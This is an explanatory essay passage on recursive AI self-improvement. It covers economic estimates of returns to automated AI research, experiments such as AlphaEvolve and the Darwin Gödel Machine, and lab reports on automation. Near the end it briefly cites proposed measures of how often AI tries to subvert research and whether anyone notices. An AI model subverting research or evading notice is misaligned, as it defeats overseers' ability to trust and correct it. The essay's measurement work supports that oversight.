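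A high plateau for speed requires much less. Once an AI can do a human researcher's work, a thousandfold improvement in hardware would let it work a thousand times faster, or let a thousand copies work at once, even if its code never improved again. Distant physical limits therefore best support the possibility of very fast minds with roughly human smartness, which Yudkowsky thought bordered on blasphemy.

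## Do estimated returns to AI research exceed the threshold?

In September 1998, Hanson asked why an AI's abilities should grow faster than its problems got harder, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had any measurements. Economists have since turned this into a question that data can help answer, which is whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI did all the research on AI software using a fixed stock of computers. Recent estimates are close to the threshold between the two, and their margins of error include both outcomes.

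### From research labor to a threshold

Most of this work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology. For AI software, it usually means efficiency, or how much the software achieves with a given amount of computing. L is research labor, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

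The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above 0 makes percentage growth slow over time.

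If AI does the research, better software also supplies more researchers. A data center that runs 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000 once each needs half as much computing. With C for the fixed amount of computing power, or compute, research labor is L = CA, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the familiar equation dA/dt = kA^p, with a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is larger than β. We can write the same condition as a ratio:

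r = λ/β > 1

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition using a method similar to a loop-gain calculation. It multiplies the strengths of the links around each feedback loop, adds the results, and checks whether the total exceeds 1. One loop runs directly from technology to further research and has a strength of 1 − β. The other runs through AI labor and has a strength of λ, so the total is p = (1 − β) + λ.

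The condition r > 1 is the modern form of the Transcend Point, with fixed compute in place of fixed power. Yudkowsky left open which scale to use, and this condition settles the choice because it is about percentage growth. For example, if r is 0.7 and λ is 1, p is about 0.57, and the AI falls short of the economists' threshold even though its absolute gains keep growing.

We can estimate r, unlike p, from the history of human research. Suppose research labor L grows at a steady rate. Efficiency A can also grow at a steady rate only if the extra labor exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labor is then λ/β, which is r. For example, if efficiency doubles every 8 months and research labor doubles every 10 months, r is 10/8, or 1.25. This means efficiency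 doubles 1.25 times each time cumulative research doubles.

### The estimates

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI made the most widely used estimates in 2024. For image recognition, they compared the fall in the computing needed to train a system to a given standard with the growth in the number of researchers. They counted everyone who had published work touching on both computer vision and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). Their median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. They also looked at four other fields.

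| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarizes these results as a return of about 1.25. But the chess programs in the study didn't use deep learning, and methods for linear programming and logic problems usually don't either. The reinforcement-learning estimate is for data, not computing. The image-recognition estimate comes closest because it measures computing in a deep-learning system, but it covers the computing needed for training, whereas L = CA depends on the computing needed to run a trained system.

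Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, adjusted these figures. They thought r might be up to twice as high if it included improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better software around the model. Including gains in what AI can do, as well as reductions in the computing power it needs, might double r again. This gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then cut it to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power and the AIs in their scenario would not. They estimated a 30% to 60% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", meaning accelerating progress on fixed hardware.

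The adjustments matter more than the data because each is a factor of about two, while the image-recognition estimate is only 1.4 times the threshold. The support for the first adjustment includes an estimate that Anthropic itself called informal.

The newest estimate is lower. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

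Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop through AI would then have about three-fifths of the strength it needs, though they think it has been getting stronger. This doesn't contradict an r above 1, because r describes what would happen after AI had taken over all the research.

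### How fast and how large?

Eth and Davidson guess that software would double in about a month when AI first takes over the research. The table shows what happens next if λ is 1, counting only completed doublings.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Software after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 8 times as good |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 32 times as good |
| 1 | the same | 4,096 times as good |
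| 1.4 | 0.82 times | infinite after 5.6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | infinite after 2.7 months |

An r of exactly 1 means each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. Hanson's objection to recursive Moore's law led to the same dividing line.

Progress could still be fast below the threshold. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that the best AI systems were improving about 64-fold a year when they wrote, including gains from growing computing power. If r were 0.7, AI systems that could already do every part of AI research would make about half that gain in their first year without any new computers.

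The value of λ does not affect the threshold, but it has a large effect on how fast software improves. *GATE* combines a λ of 0.4 with an r of 1.25, which makes β 0.32 and p only 1.08. If the first doubling takes a month, software then reaches infinity in about 18.5 months, compared with 7.7 months for the same r and a λ of 1. Studies that report only r therefore don't provide enough information to forecast speed.

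Software can't improve infinitely, so the size of the explosion depends on where r drops below 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to forecast this size by running many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, including how far software could improve before it hit its limits. They based the range for that quantity on interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient than the brain software could become. One reader thought the range was too narrow. One of the two forecasters replied that this was a fair criticism, and that a wider range would put more probability on "really dramatic" explosions. A forecast of the explosion's size therefore depends on the limits of software, which nobody knows, as the previous section discussed.

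### Adding the hardware loop

An explosion is hardest to reach through software alone, and in reality computers would improve too. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years.

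A rough calculation shows how 5% could be enough. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r of about 7 for hardware over its history and about 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022. Suppose r is 0.8 for software and 5 for hardware, and that a 1% increase in AI labor raises total hardware research by 0.05%. Doubling AI labor then doubles software research, which yields 0.8 of a doubling in efficiency. Better chips add 0.05 × 5, or 0.25 of a doubling. The total is 1.05 doublings of AI labor for each one put in, just above the threshold.

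The sum has the same form as the total loop gain at the Singularity Point, where returns through efficiency and power are added together. Yudkowsky expected software to take off first, but in this example software progress would die out without a small contribution from hardware. The 1998 definitions also include nothing like the economic loop, in which an AI that earns money pays for its own expansion.

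The hardware estimates are probably too high, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge, because they include gains that came from practice and larger factories rather than from research. The hardware loop would also be much slower than the software one.

### Can AI labor replace experiments?

The most serious objection to the software estimates is that AI research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers' ideas. The computing power available to researchers grew enormously while AI software was improving, so an estimate that counts only researchers credits them with progress that came from the added computing power.

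Suppose progress depends equally on labor and on compute for experiments, so that quadrupling either one doubles the pace. If both grew together in the past, someone who counted only researchers would conclude that λ was 1. With compute fixed, the true λ for labor is 0.5. Since β hasn't changed, an r of 1.4 becomes 0.7. Eth and Davidson also halve their range, from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run many more experiments on the same computers. In the example, r goes back up to 1.4 if the number of experiments grows in step with efficiency. But the number can grow that fast only if experiments stay the same size. Eth and Davidson admit that tests on GPT-3 may not teach researchers much once the best system is as large as some future "GPT-12".

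They also point out that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also design better experiments, catch bugs before running them, and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. These are good reasons to think labor can partly replace compute, but they aren't enough to estimate how much.

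Tadepalli cites a 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu for the possibility that labor and compute are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the same point. If so, the objection would be stronger than in the example. Each increase in AI labor would speed up progress by less than the last, and eventually even a million more AI researchers would add little because they would be waiting for the same computers. The effective λ would fall towards zero, and r would fall with it.

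Training time is another obstacle, because developers typically spend months training a leading model. An AI that had worked out how to build a better successor would still have to wait for it to be trained. Eth and Davidson answer that efficiency gains can shorten the training. If training became 30 times as efficient, developers could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

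If each training run takes the same fraction k of the time of the previous one, the total time is the length of the first run divided by (1 − k). If the first run takes two months, the total is 8 months when k is 0.75 and 20 months when k is 0.9. Eth and Davidson therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion but not prevent it. Davidson estimated separately that retraining would make the period between full automation and superhuman AI one to three times as long. But shortening the runs uses up some of the AI's gains, leaving less for everything else. Ord also doubts that training times could keep shrinking towards zero.

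### More copies or better minds?

In the equation L = CA, doubling an AI's efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of AIs. Eth and Davidson account for new abilities by counting an improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This assumes that, for any improvement, some number of extra copies of the unimproved AI would help as much.

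The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli doubts this. His own model divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute.

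Both the share of research tasks an AI can do and the compute it has can limit research output. Under Tadepalli's value for how easily one task can substitute for another, an AI that can do 90% of the tasks could raise output at most 366-fold, even with unlimited compute, because people would still have to do the remaining 10%. If the AI could do 99%, the maximum would be about 134,000-fold. But an AI that can do almost all the tasks still gets little done if it has little compute, because it has to spread that compute over more tasks.

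The model therefore has two returns:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The quantity σ, here 0.61, measures how easily one task substitutes for another. Software progress accelerates without limit only if both returns are above 1. If η is 1, the efficiency return equals r in the simpler model.

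For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons at 50% reliability and data on how long tasks take people. The estimated return is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimated return for efficiency is 1.07, so both central estimates are above the threshold, but an explosion occurs in only 49% of the simulations. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations.

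This result is surprising because people usually worry that AI lacks some human ability, not that it is too expensive to run. But it depends on the time horizons, in which Ord found weaknesses. It also assumes that the share of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking at the same rate relative to technology. If a few kinds of research judgment turned out to be much harder for AI than the rest, the capability return could fall below 1 after years above it.

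In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but growth can still explode if that share shrinks fast enough. Eth and Davidson's scenario instead begins with full automation. Tadepalli's model also qualifies Ord's view that models of efficiency give something of a lower bound because an AI could choose to improve its intelligence as well. Ord's view is right for an AI that can already do all the research, but before then, even unlimited efficiency can leave the AI waiting for people to finish their tasks.

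Like the older estimates before their adjustment, Tadepalli's 49% does not account for shortages of compute for training and experiments. The model covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking. Including these shortages could only make an explosion on fixed hardware less likely.

### Will past returns hold?

All these estimates assume that the future will resemble the past in some respect, and Eth and Davidson give one reason it might not. Whenever researchers got much more computing power, they could look for methods that worked at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. With fixed hardware they would have to keep looking for improvements at the same scale, so r could be lower than the historical figures even if experiments required no computing power.

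They also expect r to fall to zero as software approaches the best possible for its hardware, so it matters whether r is still above 1 when AI takes over the research. They think it may be, partly because the largest training runs in early 2025 already used close to 100 times as much computation as they estimate a human brain performs in thirty years. If brains can learn so much with so little computation, there should be room for better training methods. The earlier AI takes over the research, the more of this room will be left.

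Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a different problem, which is that the standard equation sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.4, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 16 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 250 times as fast. Enough researchers could therefore achieve any amount of progress by tomorrow, which Trammell finds implausible. No number of today's engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try changes, see what happens and try again.

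He suggests that at any time there is a limit to how much research effort people or AIs can usefully combine, and that better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise it. If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

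A historical r below 1 would therefore still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 would no longer establish one. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping. This would separate how well AIs work in parallel from how quickly ideas run out, which is hard to do with historical data.

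More data of the kind already available would also help. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. No explosion happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while one happens in 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

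Even for language models, Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubled every 8 months has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubled every 10 months, r could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.

Even perfect measurements couldn't settle whether growth will explode, because that also depends on returns at levels nobody has reached. Ord treats a return above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a return below 1 as limited evidence against one. He would also look at whether returns are rising or falling, and at how far and how fast the time for each round can shrink.

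An explosion that ends may matter as much in practice as one that doesn't. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month, and r is 1.4 for ten doublings and 0.7 from then on. Ord's test would correctly show that this growth never reaches infinity. But the software would still double 18 times in its first year and become about 262,000 times as good, far better than if r had stayed exactly at the threshold all year.

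## How far does AI already improve itself?

Estimates of r describe what would happen if AI did all the research. By late 2026 AI was doing part of it, including some work on its own successors, so we can look at what has happened so far.

There is plenty of evidence that AI can improve AI, a little evidence that one such gain has led to another, and so far no evidence of a loop that sustains itself. An AI that makes its successor cheaper to train has produced a gain. To show that this gain led to another, we'd need to see the successor find an improvement that the old AI would have missed. The loop would sustain itself only if such gains kept coming, at close to their original size or larger, without people making up for any shortfall.

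### AlphaEvolve and the 1%

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improved the training of the models it runs on. A user gives AlphaEvolve a problem, a starting program and an automatic way to score solutions. Gemini language models propose changes to the program, and software runs and scores each new version. An evolutionary procedure selects which programs to give the models next.

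AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini's training uses heavily. This made the routine 23% faster and cut training time by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

Because Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, this is a real case of what Yudkowsky called C being optimized by C. But the effect is small, since a training run of 100 days would finish only one day sooner. Google DeepMind doesn't report that a model trained this way found an improvement its predecessor had missed, so the result doesn't show that one gain led to another. The labor saved may matter more, since optimizing such routines used to take weeks of expert work and now takes days of automated experiments.

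AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power, and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. According to daily.dev, AlphaEvolve was in regular use by 2026, including on the design of the next generation of those chips. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve its hardware only after its software had improved rapidly, but AlphaEvolve produced small gains in both at about the same time.

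People still choose the problems and decide how to score the answers. Google DeepMind says its team could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months learning how to frame problems so that AlphaEvolve could make progress. Simply asking for a new lower bound on a mathematical quantity often didn't work.

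### An agent that rewrites its own code

The best evidence that one gain can lead to another comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

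The experiment began with a simple coding agent, made of a language model and code that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, a fixed procedure picked an agent from an archive, favoring those that scored well and had few descendants. That agent studied the records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code. Lenat had found that EURISKO's changes to its control code always caused bugs, but here broken versions were discarded.

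After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Practical improvements included viewing a few lines instead of a whole file, and making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the agents that could improve their own ability to make changes kept getting better. Some of the later gains therefore seem to have depended on earlier ones. Scores on these tests are noisy, so repeating the comparison many times would help, but a single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and is expensive.

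The experiment doesn't show that the process could sustain itself. The language model, the tests and the procedure for choosing agents stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further improvement.

Keeping the model fixed may also have hidden part of the effect. When Zhang and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original agent and 59.5% in the improved one. Another model, o3-mini, improved only from 23% to 33%. The value of better code around a model therefore depends a great deal on the model, and a loop that improved both might do much better than one that improved either alone.

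### What later systems changed

Researchers have since begun to change some of the parts that Zhang and colleagues left fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, systems that can also edit the procedure that produces the changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors, guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

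Judging an agent by its successors comes closer to measuring the loop gain than its own test score does, because a mediocre agent can have excellent successors. In the SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the new agents at rounds 4 and 56 each scored worse than their parents, but each had a descendant that outscored every earlier agent.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to reduce the number of experiments an AI needs. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* describes their Dream-RSI, which builds simulators from records of earlier searches and uses them to test thousands of search strategies. If the simulators are accurate, Dream-RSI would weaken the objection that AI researchers will spend their time waiting for computers to run experiments. But the simulators may be least accurate for strategies unlike any in the records, and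 a major discovery would probably come from one of those strategies.

Ord lists "Autoresearch", a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among the minor examples of automated AI research so far. It uses AI to run experiments that improve AI systems step by step. Such a project becomes recursive self-improvement only if the improved system takes over the experiments, because a model that keeps tuning a different model does not itself improve.

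Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list five things that a self-improving system might change: its weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. They reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that change all five, which they call "currently theoretical". The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only its code. The list helps identify what an experiment left fixed, but it isn't a test for the threshold, because a system could change all five while each gain was half the size of the last.

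### Google DeepMind's two accounts

A laboratory's whole research effort is a better test of self-improvement than any one experiment, because it includes the steps that experiments leave to people. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

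The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) that AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. But staff handed only 11.9% of code changes over to an agent completely in September, up from 7.5% in April, and the rest still needed a person's input. People also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

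The assessment rested on a survey of 12 senior staff and on measurements such as an internal index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, which is about 30% faster. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no acceleration or a noticeable one. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

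Others at Google sounded more excited. Co-founder Sergey Brin said that same week that the company was starting to move toward recursive self-improvement. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had run Google DeepMind since August, credited advances in recursive self-improvement for its faster releases and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. The Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure for the size of the effect.

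Both accounts could be accurate. Google released three more Gemini 4 models between the report and the interview, and AI's contribution may have grown in that time. AI could also have helped with each model without making research much faster overall. Still, the October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements. Frequent releases are weak evidence by themselves because a company can release models more often by making each improvement smaller. Alphabet was also spending about $205 billion that year on AI infrastructure and other projects.

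### Why 75% of the code can mean so little

Writing code is only one part of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI writes 75% of the code instantly, the project takes 77.5% as long, so research goes 1.29 times as fast. If people then spend half the saved time checking the AI's code, the speedup falls to 1.13 times. An effect of either size would be hard to detect with Google DeepMind's index.

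The general formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when one part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time spent on steps only people can do, and s is the factor by which AI speeds up everything else.

| Share of time on human-only steps | AI makes the rest 2 times as fast | AI makes the rest 10 times as fast | AI makes the rest instant |
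|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The last column shows the maximum overall speedup. If people have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, no AI can make the whole process more than five times as fast.

The cap also weakens the loop long before research speed reaches it. With a human-only share of 20%, overall speed rises by 50% when AI goes from speeding up the rest of the work 2 times to 4 times, but by only 11% when it goes from 16 times to 32 times. Each doubling of the AI's speed raises overall speed by a smaller percentage than the one before, so a strong loop needs the human-only share to keep shrinking.

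The share may well shrink. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. But we can't tell from current trends how fast this will happen. The share of code changes that Google DeepMind's staff hand over completely to AI would take more than eight years to reach 100% if it kept rising by 4.4 percentage points every five months, but less than two years if it kept growing by the same proportion.

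The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that none can replace another. Tadepalli's model allows some replacement, so an AI that can do 90% of the tasks could raise output up to 366-fold in that model, compared with 10-fold under the formula. Real research is probably somewhere in between. A team that can run many more experiments can make up for choosing some of them poorly, but it can't make up for studying the wrong question.

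The loop gain depends on what changes when the AI improves, so even a perfect measure of how much work AI does wouldn't be enough to calculate it. Suppose a model writes 75% of a laboratory's code, and its successor also writes 75%, no faster and no better. Both models contribute a great deal, but the improvement from one to the next has added nothing to coding, so the loop gain through coding is zero.

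### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published measurements of how AI affects their research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists them. Both companies track staff productivity. OpenAI also reports the speed of experiments, and how often agents succeed and need help on tasks of different lengths. Neither has proposed a threshold for these measurements at which it would limit automation.

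OpenAI's figures on how often agents need help may be the most relevant to the self-improvement loop, because they could show how quickly humans' share of the work is shrinking. Productivity figures are harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said some of the strongest engineers he has met hand over almost all their coding to AI. Neither this nor Google DeepMind's 75% figure implies, by itself, that the research process is fast.

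An unsigned digest, Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), reports a larger gain at OpenAI. According to the digest, the company's Codex team had GPT-5.5 analyze weeks of traffic and write better rules for spreading the load across servers, for a gain of over 20%. If the same servers can now do 20% more work, this matters more than a 1% cut in training time, because OpenAI could use them to run 20% more AI researchers. But the company probably couldn't repeat this many times, since better rules leave less idle capacity to recover.

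iXBT reports that specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months. These specialists know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but this is a forecast, and self-improvement they call "full" could still have a loop gain well below 1.

The experiments so far give this forecast only limited support. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine worked on tasks that a computer could score. The steps that still need people at Google DeepMind, such as choosing research directions, are much harder to score, so progress on scorable tasks may not carry over to them.

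### What would measure the loop?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects. Several concern oversight, such as how often AI tries to subvert research and whether anyone notices. The ones most relevant to the loop are:

- how well people, AI, and people working with AI do on the same research tasks
- how much less computing it takes each year to reach a given level of performance
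- how researchers spend their time
- how a laboratory divides its computing power between different activities
- what share of its research budget goes on computing rather than staff

They recommend using the measures together because each can mislead. For example, spending on computing might rise because AI is replacing researchers or because the company is training a larger model. Benchmarks mostly test software engineering, while real research has vaguer goals and takes longer. Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are easy to collect but less objective than an experiment.

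Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement at Google DeepMind, has suggested an informal sign of progress. In remarks quoted by iXBT, he said that the self-improvement loop speeds up when the team that fine-tunes a model starts asking for time on Argon instead of raw chips. If the team is choosing well, an extra hour of AI labor is then worth more to it than an extra hour of experiments. Chan and colleagues' measure of how laboratories divide their computing power would show such a shift.

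None of the 14 directly measures the loop gain, but the comparison of people with and without AI could come close if researchers repeated it for successive models. Chan and colleagues warn that differences in people's skills make results from different years hard to compare. A laboratory could reduce this problem by testing its old and new models at the same time and randomly assigning the models to teams from the same pool of researchers.

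Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is a 15% rise in productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To meet it, a model three points better than its predecessor would have to make the same teams about 52% more productive. The 9% per point implied by engineers' reports would give only 30%, so the experiment would need enough teams to distinguish a 52% gain from a 30% gain.
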